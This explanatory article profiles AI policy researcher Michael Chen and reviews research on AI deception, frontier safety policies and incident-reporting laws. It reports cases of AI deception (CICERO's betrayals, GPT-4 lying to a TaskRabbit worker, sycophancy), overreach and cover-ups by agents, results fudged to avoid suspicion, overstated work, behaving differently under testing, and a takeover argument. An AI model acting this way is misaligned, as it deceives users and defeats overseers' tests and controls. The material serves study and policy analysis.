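# Michael Chen on AI deception and the safety policies of frontier AI companies

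## Who Michael Chen is and what he has worked on

Michael Chen is an AI policy researcher who advises the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2023 he co-wrote a survey of deception by AI systems. He later worked at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, where he advised AI companies on the protocols they publish for limiting severe risks. In June 2026 he joined Cal OES, which collects the companies' reports of serious incidents.

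Deception matters to company safety policies because a company that promises to test its models for dangerous abilities has to be able to trust the tests. One risk Chen and his co-authors discussed in the survey was that a model might behave safely during testing in order to secure its release.

### Stripe, Berkeley and the Center for AI Safety

Most public information about Chen's career comes from short biographies by his employers and host institutions, which give few dates. METR's staff page, *Michael Chen*, lists earlier work on cloud infrastructure and AI applications at the payments company Stripe, and research on deception and hazardous knowledge in large language models (systems trained on huge amounts of text to produce text). MATS, a research training programme for which Chen is a mentor, adds on its page *Michael Chen* that he did research at the Center for Human-Compatible AI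 at UC Berkeley on learning human preferences for language models. This roughly means working out which answers people prefer, so that developers can train a model to give them. MATS names no paper from Berkeley and gives no year, so it is unclear whether he did that work before or after Stripe.

Chen co-wrote *AI Deception* (2023) with Peter Park, Simon Goldstein, Aidan O'Gara and Dan Hendrycks, and was listed fourth of the five authors. The paper argued that a range of AI systems had already learned to deceive people, in the sense of systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of an outcome other than the truth. Chen gave his affiliation as the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit.

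The hazardous-knowledge paper is almost certainly *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), though METR does not give a title and Michael Chen is a common name. A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models. The paper lists a Michael Chen at the Center for AI Safety, the same affiliation as on the deception survey, and Hendrycks worked on both. It has more than fifty authors, and Chen is not among those marked as lead contributors.

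WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The test uses proxy questions because a public exam on how to build a weapon would itself help attackers. Its thousands of multiple-choice questions cover topics in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that are adjacent to the dangerous knowledge, lead up to it, or form one component of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. Li and colleagues also used the test to develop a form of "unlearning", a way of removing knowledge from a finished model. Their method disrupts the model's internal activity on hazardous text while keeping it close to the original on harmless text. It sharply lowered scores on WMDP and mostly preserved scores on general tests.

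Li and colleagues point out that a model that scores badly probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one that scores well may still be unable to put the steps together. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one, at least if the model answers as well as it can.

### What METR is

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, pronounced "meter") began as ARC Evals, a project inside the Alignment Research Center. According to METR's *Updates*, ARC Evals announced on 19 September 2023 that it would leave the center, and on 4 December it became a standalone nonprofit and took its present name.

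METR now says it studies the most capable AI agents to find out whether the companies building them are heading towards a loss of control. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer instead of only answering questions. In its first years, METR mostly measured what agents could do, from small code edits to autonomous AI research. More recently it has also studied whether agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone would notice and be able to stop them. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

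Donations pay for nearly all of this, along with a small technical assistance contract from the European AI Office. METR takes no funding from AI companies and turns down donations from employees of frontier developers. But it does rely on the companies for large amounts of free model access, which it could hardly work without.

### How a frontier safety policy works

Much of Chen's work at METR concerned frontier safety policies, which are companies' published protocols for testing their models for severe risks and limiting those risks. By its own account, METR introduced the idea in 2023. The first company policy followed that September, and twelve companies had published one by December 2025. Chris Painter of METR explained in a 2025 talk, *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, that these policies were first called "responsible scaling policies". Companies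 have since chosen their own names, and Painter uses "frontier safety policy" because it isn't specific to any company. The term in California law is "frontier AI framework".

The "if-then" in Painter's title is a fair summary of the mechanism. Suppose OpenAI is preparing a new model. Its policy, which METR quotes in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), contains several capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. One of them lies at the point where a model could give meaningful help to a novice, someone with only basic relevant training, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. (The comparison is with the tools available in 2021, so the question is what the model adds.)

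OpenAI's staff then test the model against that description. A poor prompt or a missing tool can make a capable model look harmless, so they have to test it in a way that brings out its full abilities, which is called capability elicitation. If the results show that the model has crossed the threshold, OpenAI has committed not to deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A higher threshold, "Critical", covers abilities that would open up a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent. At that level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

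Much depends on the word "sufficiently". Amazon's policy is similarly vague in committing the development team to apply "appropriate" safeguards once tests show that a model has crossed a threshold. Policies of this kind are fairly clear about the order of events but much vaguer about how much protection is enough, which the company initially decides for itself.

Most of the safeguards either limit what users can get out of the model or protect its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Developers can limit what users get by restricting access, for example, or by training the model to refuse certain requests. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines without the developer's filters, so a theft can undo all the other safeguards.

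Keeping a model from the public does not remove its risks, because developers also use their own models inside the company, often before public release. This practice is called internal use. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before deployment was not an adequate way to manage risk, since a model can be dangerous before it is released. A year later, METR assessed this risk in a pilot study for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and the study covered the AI agents working inside their own companies. The main worry with internal use is loss of control, meaning an AI system acting outside the control of its developer or user. An agent that writes a company's code has opportunities to do this that a public chatbot lacks.

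### What Chen did there

While at METR, Michael Chen advised AI companies on frontier safety policies and gave feedback on emerging regulation in the United States and the EU, according to his Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative profile. MATS adds that he advised leading developers on how to assess, reduce and openly disclose catastrophic risks. He also dealt with US government bodies, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (part of the national standards institute NIST), on model testing.

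METR's submissions to governments in those years give an idea of what such feedback looks like, though they aren't evidence of Chen's personal opinions. In 2024 METR commented on NIST's draft guidance for generative AI. Later that year it suggested to the US AI Safety Institute that a draft on misuse should include more on capability elicitation and on safeguards that hold up under attack. It also sent the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposals on security and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). In March 2025 it gave the White House science office a list of priorities for the federal AI action plan.

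Chen also helped with outside checks on companies. MATS mentions a review of a developer's report on sabotage risk but does not name the developer. Sabotage risk is the risk that an AI agent secretly works against the people or organisation using it. METR published two reviews that fit this description, both of reports by Anthropic, while Chen was on its staff or shortly before he moved to California. METR (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version of the report on Claude Opus 4.6 and then the revised version of 3 March. Anthropic gave METR unredacted text and other non-public material for both reviews. Chen may have worked on either.

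He also contributed to a catalogue of incidents in which AI agents went beyond what their operators intended, work similar to what he now does for the state.

### The post in California

Chen was still at METR on 29 January 2026, when he and Miles Kodama published a guide to AI regulation that listed METR contact addresses. Friedrich (2026), in *CCST Launches California AI Science Residency Program on Frontier AI Safety*, gives June as the start of Chen's California residency. METR now lists him as former policy staff.

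The California Council on Science and Technology (CCST), a nonprofit that the state legislature established in 1988, formally employs the advisor and places him full-time at Cal OES under a written agreement. According to CCST's job notice, *AI Science Advisor to California Governor's Office of Emergency Services* (2026), the advisor sits with the agency's senior staff. CCST asked candidates to commit to at least one year. It placed a second advisor, Justin Norman, at the California Department of Technology.

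Cal OES, an emergency agency, needs an AI expert because of Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), California's frontier AI law of 2025. Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for company staff, that developers must report critical safety incidents to Cal OES. Large developers must also send it regular summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. Someone at the agency must be able to judge the quality of these documents. Chen's brief closely matches their contents, covering critical safety incidents, AI and cyber defence, and the risks of internal use, including sabotage by agents and the automation of AI research. He advises the agency's leadership, and Friedrich's announcement does not give him any power to enforce the law.

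He is also studying part-time for a doctorate in engineering science at Oxford, where he is an affiliate of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The topics he offers to supervise at MATS, which give some idea of his interests, include practical improvements to company safety policies, the California and EU rules, and tests for dangerous capabilities, especially those related to loss of control. He is also interested in making frontier safety practices more likely to be adopted in China, for instance through analysis of the EU and California rules.

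### Signed work and METR's work

Besides the deception survey, the WMDP paper and the guide with Kodama, Chen's name is also on a report that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published on 10 November 2026. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) advise California on implementing SB 53. The title refers to the bargain they see in the law, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies get the means to check the companies' claims. They regard SB 53 as a first step and want California to build up its capacity to test models, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for the possibility that AI comes to automate AI research completely.

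Scott Singer was the report's lead writer. Chen was in a writing group of twelve, along with Marta Ziosi of the Ada Lovelace Institute and others from universities, think tanks and nonprofits. A note says Chen completed the work at Oxford, so there is no reason to read the report as the position of METR or Cal OES. With thirteen writers, it is also hard to attribute any single recommendation to Chen.

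It is harder to tell whether Chen contributed to the documents METR issued in its own name. The most important of these is *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison of company policies that METR first published in August 2024 and has since updated. Chen may well have contributed to it, since his job was to advise companies on such policies, but METR's citation for it lists only METR as the author.

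## Whether AI systems already deceive people

Park and colleagues released their survey as a preprint in August 2023 and published it in the journal *Patterns* on 10 May 2024. The strongest form of their thesis is that a company can set out to build an honest AI system and still end up with one that has learned to deceive people. Most of the evidence for this claim comes from a single program, a game player called CICERO.

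### What counts as deception

Park and colleagues define deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, such as winning a game, pleasing a user or imitating a text. This definition excludes chatbots that make up facts by accident. It also excludes deepfakes, because the deceiver is a person.

Park and colleagues define deception by a system's behaviour, not by what it believes or intends. They ask whether the system regularly leads others to false beliefs in a way that its training would explain, and whether people would call the same pattern deceptive in a human. On the traditional account of lying, a speaker says something they believe to be false and intends the listener to believe it. Researchers disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs or intentions at all, so anyone applying that account to a chatbot would have to settle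 the disagreement first.

In an appendix they do make a case that machines can have beliefs, though their thesis doesn't depend on it. The case relies on functionalism, the view that a state counts as a belief because of the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. If attributing goals to a model is the best way to predict when it will answer honestly, a functionalist has some reason to think that the model has goals.

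This definition is broad. Developers train language models to predict text or to win people's approval, neither of which is the same as telling the truth, so the clause about "some outcome other than the truth" excludes very little of what these models write. Whether a model's false statement counts as deceptive therefore depends almost entirely on whether it is "systematic". Park and colleagues accept that a model repeating a popular myth, such as that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis, is being deceptive because it is imitating its training text. They warn, however, that such cases are "more complex" than a calculated lie.

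It is also a little unclear who has to be deceived. Park and colleagues counted over a dozen systems in the preprint that had learned to deceive "other agents", but in their summary for the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, they wrote "human users". In one of their examples, simulated organisms learned to "play dead" during tests that removed fast replicators. The organisms were evading a piece of software, so it is hard to say who held a false belief.

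### CICERO

Diplomacy is a board game of military conquest in which players negotiate, form alliances and break them. Meta built the AI system CICERO to play it against people, and according to Park and colleagues, CICERO beat human experts.

Meta's researchers had tried to make CICERO honest. They trained it on what they called a "truthful" subset of their data, and to send messages that matched the moves it expected to make. They described the result as "largely honest and helpful". Mike Lewis, one of the developers, wrote on Twitter that CICERO would "never intentionally backstab", because all its messages corresponded to actions it was planning at the time. If Lewis was right, CICERO could break a promise only if its plans changed after it made the promise.

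Park and colleagues checked this against the transcripts of the games. In Game 438141, CICERO played France against human opponents. It first agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone moved into the North Sea. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany they were ready to attack. It won the game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

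The order of the messages makes this case strong. CICERO had already agreed on the attack with Germany when it promised to protect England, so it can't have changed its plan after making the promise. It may still have composed its messages to England without taking account of its arrangement with Germany, which would make it inconsistent rather than cunning. That distinction matters little under the survey's definition, as long as the pattern recurs and helps CICERO win.

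The other examples are weaker. In one, CICERO agreed on a demilitarised zone with England and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another, playing Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia and, when the Russian player asked why, replied that it had expected Russia to betray it. Both fit Lewis's account reasonably well. In a third, CICERO's servers went down for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, it answered that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. This may only imitate how people chat during games, but it was false, and it would have helped CICERO pass for a human.

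Park and colleagues report "numerous" deceptions that Meta's paper had left out, but they don't give a rate. Their survey therefore doesn't show how often CICERO's promises were false when it made them, or whether human players were any more honest. The transcripts are good evidence that Meta's honesty training did not fully work, but they show little about how badly it failed.

### Bluffs, flattery and false explanations

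Several of the survey's other examples also play games. Pluribus, a poker program from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, bluffed professional players into folding by making a large bet without the best cards. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, learned to send troops to one area as a distraction from an attack elsewhere. An earlier Meta system for bargaining pretended to want items it had no use for, so that it could later "concede" them. Park and colleagues also describe a simulated robot that OpenAI trained to grasp a ball, using human reviewers' approval as the reward. Although the robot had no information that people were watching, it learned to hold its hand between the camera and the ball, which made it look as if it had grasped the ball.

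In the best-known example from a language model, GPT-4 deceived a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, was testing whether GPT-4 could get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker questioned GPT-4's identity, it pretended to have a vision impairment.

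GPT-4 seems to have come up with the lie itself, but much of the plan around it came from the researcher. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a tester gave GPT-4 hints several times when it got stuck, but maintain that nobody suggested lying. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) adds that the researcher thought of using TaskRabbit and also did the web browsing, because GPT-4 couldn't. Accounts of the case often omit both facts. The prompts and the transcript are not public, so outsiders can't check what the hints were.

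Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is much better documented. In one experiment that Park and colleagues cite, researchers gave models a short biography of a user and then asked a political question. The models tended to give the answer expected of someone with that background, such as supporting gun control when the user was a Democrat. This tendency was stronger in larger models.

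In the last group of cases, a model gives a reason for its answer that isn't the real one. Researchers wrote pairs of short stories that differed only in the race and gender of the characters, and asked a model who was committing a crime. The model's explanations cited other details in the story, but its choice of culprit depended on race and gender.

### Whether deception needs an intention

A natural objection is that Park and colleagues are describing something other than deception, because deception requires intent. According to Tarsney's *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024), Ward and colleagues (2023) define deception as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver does not believe to be true.

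Tarsney, a philosopher, wants by contrast to keep mental states out of the definition altogether. The survey's wording, in Tarsney's view, arguably still attributes intentions to the machine through phrases like "as a way of promoting an outcome", and it requires a third party to judge which beliefs are false. Tarsney instead calls a statement deceptive about a question if it tends to move the listener away from the beliefs she would endorse after seeing all the available relevant information and having enough time to think. Researchers could in principle measure this by giving people the information and the time. Tarsney defends the definition on practical grounds, since a system that can talk its operators into connecting it to other computers is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head". *Generative AI and Four Types of Deception* (2025), an essay on the blog of the American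 Philosophical Association, also counts unintended deception as deception.

Another reply keeps intention but tests for it through behaviour. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) explains the test with a small game. A defender is either strong or weak, and an attacker can't see which. An honest defender would retreat when weak, but one who always stands firm hides the weakness, and the attacker stays away. The test is whether the defender would still bluff if the attacker were certain to stay away anyway. If the defender would instead retreat when weak, the bluff was intended to prevent an attack.

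This test could be applied to CICERO by asking whether it would still have promised to protect England if England had been certain to leave the North Sea open anyway. If not, CICERO made the promise to get that result, and the objection about intention is much weaker. The survey does not include such a test.

### Bluffing as part of the game

Bluffing in poker isn't considered dishonest, because all the players have agreed to a game that allows it. A program that couldn't bluff would be bad at poker. The same goes for feints in StarCraft and, to some extent, betrayal in Diplomacy.

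The survey is best defended as an account of what AI systems can learn, not of whether they behaved badly. Pluribus and AlphaStar are evidence that training a system to win can make it good at misleading people, even if nobody programmed it to be. Meta's researchers said their bargaining system had "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design". This point is fair but modest, because a system that bluffs when the rules reward bluffing gives little reason to expect lies where the rules forbid them. CICERO is more troubling because its developers had tried to prevent deception.

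### Lessons from the ape-language experiments

The most thorough methodological criticism comes from Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. They criticize research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not want. The claim that AI systems scheme is stronger than the survey's claim, but the two bodies of research share examples, including the TaskRabbit case.

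Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI deception to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee who signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between a chimp called Nim and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it. Summerfield and colleagues think studies of AI repeat several of the same mistakes. The studies rely on striking examples without saying how often the behaviour occurs. They often lack a control condition, so error or obedience could explain the result. One study of chess defined a "hack" broadly enough to include a move that was merely unexpected.

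They also suspect that models' behavior seems alarming partly because of the menacing cover stories used in the tests. If a model is told to recommend one dessert and is then given evidence that another is better, it may waver between the two, and no one would be alarmed. The same wavering looks sinister when the instructions concern shutting the model down. They also object to describing models with mental terms such as "pretending" or "willing", comparing a model to an actor who can play a gangster without being one.

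Some of this criticism applies to the survey. Park and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 sent a burglar to the room with the cheaper item 98.33% of the time, but the prompt had told the model that it wanted to protect the expensive one. Following instructions would explain the result just as well. The actor comparison is a weaker objection because Park and colleagues had already answered a version of it. They wrote that a model that only plays roles can still take on a deceptive role unexpectedly, and the listener ends up with the same false belief.

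The experiments on sycophancy and false explanations are the survey's best-controlled evidence, because they compare conditions that differ in one respect. But they concern the behaviour least like lying, and the survey's evidence for the cases most like lying is mostly anecdotal.

### Incidents since the survey

There are now many more anecdotes, some of them from real work. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention, and it listed 44 in June 2026. It is probably the catalogue that Chen contributed to, although METR's staff page on him does not mention it.

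METR scores each incident on two scales, overreach and deception. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond the scope of its task, for instance by getting around a safeguard. Deception covers the steps it took to avoid detection or hide what it had done. This definition is narrower than the survey's and closer to the everyday meaning, so it excludes sycophantic answers.

Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* describes an example from METR's wider risk report, in which an agent accidentally saw the correct answer to its problem and then deliberately widened its margin of error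 so that the result wouldn't look "implausibly tight". Analysis of the model's internal activity found signs associated with "avoiding suspicion", which makes an innocent mistake an unlikely explanation.

METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, which partly addresses Summerfield and colleagues' complaint about contrived scenarios. But the catalogue can't resolve their complaint about frequency. Eighteen of the incidents came from METR's own capability tests, chosen as the most interesting of more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. Another 21 came from reports Anthropic publishes with its models, which probably reflects how much Anthropic discloses. OpenAI had published three more, and companies shared two anonymously. METR says it can't rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

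*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* searched two collections of coding sessions for behaviors including "overselling", which means presenting work as better than it is. It found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions in one collection and 0.1% of 3,627 in the other. These rates differ too much for either to represent coding agents in general. Both are low, but agents now write so much code that even a low rate would mean many incidents.

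The most serious case so far came from a test of hacking ability run by AISI itself, as Scientific American reported in *AI agents went rogue again* in August 2026. An agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 researched the maintainers of a real software project, invented online identities and pressed one of them to approve malicious code. When challenged, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. Across 122 runs with seven models, AISI counted 19 actions outside the scope of the test, 17 of them by Mythos 5.

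Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute criticised talk of agents "going rogue". "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and disabled the developers' safety filters, and some of the prompts were misconfigured. Mitchell thinks the word "rogue" obscures these human decisions. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) made a similar complaint about the term. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, replied that agents from several developers keep choosing routes that nobody authorised. He said the companies still can't prevent this, despite having "multibillion-dollar incentives" to do so.

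Mitchell's point repeats the bluffing objection, and it explains the hacking better than the cover-up. In some runs, the agents exceeded their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended. According to AISI's report, nobody had specifically told the Mythos 5 agent to deceive a real person, but it edited its earlier activity and considered coming back under a new identity.

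### What would settle the dispute

Part of the disagreement is over what to call deception, since two people can agree on every message CICERO sent and still differ on whether the word applies. By the survey's definition, AI systems already deceive people, and the sycophancy experiments alone would be enough to show it. Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, applies a stricter standard for scheming, which is that models "knowingly deceive humans to pursue their own goals". There is much less evidence of that. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them or appear to, but outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent taking egregious actions to gain long-term power.

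Experiments could settle much of the rest. Honest mistakes should sometimes make an agent's work look better and sometimes worse, so if its false reports nearly always make the work look better, error is a poor explanation. Researchers could also remove the benefit of a false statement and see whether the model returns to telling the truth, as in the game with the attacker and the defender. Internal measurements would also help if they could reliably show whether a model represents a statement as false while making it.

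Whether an AI system intends to deceive is partly testable. Tarsney suggests that a system that intends to deceive might do so in a wider range of circumstances than one that deceives only out of habit. Researchers could block a model's usual way of misleading people and see whether it finds another.

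## The risks of AI deception and the proposed remedies

In their survey, Park and colleagues discuss three ways that deceptive AI systems could cause harm. People may misuse the systems, the systems may slowly influence those who rely on them, and developers may lose control of them. The survey proposes four remedies: duties to assess risk, laws that make bots identify themselves, research on detecting deception, and training that makes models less deceptive. According to its statement of contributions, Chen ran fact-finding experiments on CICERO and worked with Goldstein and Hendrycks on the section about training. Park and Goldstein did most of the planning and writing, so Chen may not have drafted the proposals on regulation, though he endorsed them as a coauthor.

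### Misuse by people

In cases of misuse, a person uses an AI system's skill at deception for their own ends. Fraudsters used to have to choose between a careful con aimed at one victim and a crude message sent to thousands, but an AI system can tailor a con to each of thousands of victims. Park and colleagues cite scam calls that imitate the voice of a relative or business associate, and convincing phishing emails that cost almost nothing to produce. They expect fake news written for individual voters, and messages that impersonate election officials and give false voting instructions. They also suggest that a system could find people at risk of radicalisation, pose as a sympathetic friend and feed them increasingly violent propaganda.

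The survey's evidence on fraud is real but fits its thesis badly. Park and colleagues exclude deepfakes, which include cloned voices, from their definition of deception. Most of the frauds they cite need only a system that can copy a voice or write a fluent email. Learned deception would matter more in a long conversation, where the system has to detect the victim's doubts and adjust its story. The survey's closest example is GPT-4's false claim to have a vision impairment.

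### Slow effects on users

Sycophancy and the repetition of popular myths cause harm more gradually. People are less likely to check an answer that pleases them, so Park and colleagues expect the resulting false beliefs to last longer than those from ordinary errors. Misconceptions may also become harder to dispel as people turn to chatbots instead of Wikipedia, where human editors correct mistakes. If chatbots give left-wing and right-wing users answers that match their politics, both groups may become more extreme. Park and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a model answered less accurately when the user's profile suggested little education, which could widen the divide between graduates and everyone else.

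Park and colleagues call growing dependence on AI "enfeeblement." People who never hear bad news from a system may challenge it less and let it make more of their decisions. In a study of chess advice, people deferred to a confident but untrustworthy program even when a trustworthy one also advised them.

These mechanisms are plausible, but apart from the chess study, the evidence mostly concerns what models tell people. The survey includes no measurements of how users' politics or beliefs change over months of flattering answers.

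### Passing a safety test it should fail

Developers test a model for harmful behaviour and release it if it passes. But a test only shows how the model behaves during the test. A model that can recognise when it is being tested, and behaves better then, could pass and still behave harmfully after release.

In the survey's example, simulated organisms "played dead". The experimenter measured how fast each variant copied itself in a test environment and eliminated the fast ones, hoping to be left with slow ones. Slow copiers passed the test, but so did organisms that copied slowly only during the test. They had the advantage outside the test, so the trick spread. Park and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, which programmed its diesel engines to pollute less during emissions tests. Nobody programmed the organisms to cheat, however. A developer who keeps adjusting a model until it passes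 a safety test may unintentionally apply similar pressure.

The organisms had an easier job than a language model would, because they faced the same test every generation and needed only one trick. A language model would have to recognise tests it had never seen. METR's *Notes* reported in November 2026 that recent models can increasingly tell alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, from capability tests, often because a setting looks fake or a task looks like bait. The study covered 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests.

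O'Brien explains in *Evaluation Awareness* that a model can exploit this by hiding its abilities or by appearing safer and more cooperative than it is. Hiding abilities would directly undermine company safety policies, because a model that hid a dangerous ability could seem to fall below a capability threshold.

It is less clear whether models already behave better when they recognise a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 faced a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). The experiment took a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls it "very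 tentative".

OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. So developers can't assume that models behave best when tested. But if results depend on what a model thinks the test is for, a model that guesses correctly could still look safer than it is.

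Park and colleagues then argue that deception could lead beyond cheated tests to an AI takeover. Staying in operation and gaining power help with almost any goal, so a system with an unintended goal might seek both, and deception would help it do so. If AI systems came to control most economic resources, they could lobby with selective information or fund misleading research, and the humans nominally in charge could become figureheads. This argument requires many more assumptions than the one about testing. The organisms support the step about testing but provide very little evidence about the rest.

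### Duties to assess risk

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. Park and colleagues want any system capable of deception to start in one of the top two, "high" or "unacceptable". The Act bans systems in the "unacceptable" level. Developers of high-risk systems would have to test regularly for deception, give regulators technical documentation before release, keep logs and report incidents. They could not release a system until reliable safety tests had proven it trustworthy.

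One problem is that the survey's definition of deception includes sycophancy, so nearly every chatbot would count as high-risk and the label would no longer distinguish the dangerous ones. Park and colleagues accept that poker programs would count too, arguing that techniques developed for games can spread to other products. They suggest that an ethics board might have steered Meta away from Diplomacy towards a more cooperative game.

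If deceptive systems can cheat safety tests, passing a test can't prove them trustworthy. Park and colleagues ask for *reliable* tests, but nobody can yet be sure of having one, so requiring proof before release depends heavily on progress in detecting deception.

The main laws on frontier AI instead apply to developers that use a very large amount of computing power in training, whether or not the model has shown signs of deception. Kodama and Chen summarised the California and EU rules in January 2026. METR updated the summary on 28 July 2026, after Chen had left, adding Illinois and also crediting Garrett Xu.

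California's SB 53 comes closest to addressing the survey's concern. Developers must report "deceptive subversion by a model of its developer's controls" to Cal OES, where Chen now works, within 15 days of discovering it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million face fines of up to $1 million per violation if they fail to report an incident or follow their own published framework.

Kodama and Chen note that the statute's deception category excludes deceptive behaviour in tests designed to elicit it. This is sensible, since having to report every such result would give a company a reason to stop looking. The behaviour must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, which probably rules out most of the everyday cover-ups in METR's incident catalogue. The category covers only deception of the developer, so a lie to a stranger, such as Mythos 5's in the AISI test, would count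 only if it met another of the law's definitions of an incident, such as a death or injury from loss of control.

A reporting duty also has a weakness, because the 15 days begin when the developer discovers the deception. The better a model is at deceiving its developer, the less likely the developer is to discover and report the deception.

| Law | Deadline for reporting incidents | Independent checks | Timetable |
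|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | No required audit | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Outside testing of most new frontier models, under the Code | Duties since August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | No required audit | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | Yearly audit from 2028 | From 1 January 2027 |

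All three state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York requires more detailed frameworks than California does. The Illinois auditors will check whether a company has followed its procedures, not whether its models are safe. California's legislature dropped an audit requirement that would have started in 2030 to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without audits, enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 does protect whistleblowers, including employees who manage risk and report a catastrophic danger.

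Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it. Meta has not, and must show compliance another way. The Code covers harmful manipulation, which California's list of risks omits, but the incident types Kodama and Chen list for the Code do not include deceiving the developer. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the Act defines a "serious incident" in terms of AI systems, not the models underneath them. The European Commission has tried to fill part of this gap by counting serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but neither its guidelines nor the Code is binding.

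None of these laws puts the burden of proof where the survey proposed. *Trust but Verify*, the 2026 report that Chen also co-signed, gives a reason for a lighter approach. Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which rules made too early may lock in policies that don't work, while waiting leaves the public exposed. They defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules. The survey's proposal was more precautionary, but the difference shows little about whether Chen changed his mind.

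### Making bots identify themselves

Park and colleagues want companies to tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot, and chatbots to introduce themselves as AI. They also want AI-generated images and videos to be clearly marked, for example with a thick red border. One case they had in mind was a mental-health provider that used GPT-3 in counselling without making this clear to users.

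A rule like this works best against businesses that prefer to obey the law. Park and colleagues recognise that a scammer will remove the border. They suggest backing up visible labels with watermarks (statistical patterns in the output that are hard to remove), company databases where people could look up a suspicious text, and digital signatures that prove a person made something. Disclosure also does nothing about sycophancy, since people who ask ChatGPT for advice already know it is a machine.

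The EU adopted a similar rule in 2024. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless it is obvious. The Act as adopted set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. American rules vary by state and tend to be narrower. A California law passed in 2018 and in effect since July 2019 forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity to sell them something or influence their vote. A second California law, passed in 2025, covers companion chatbots, which offer users friendship or emotional support. It requires a notice wherever a reasonable person might think they were talking to a human. State legislatures more widely were concerned about companion chatbots that year, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

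### Detecting deception

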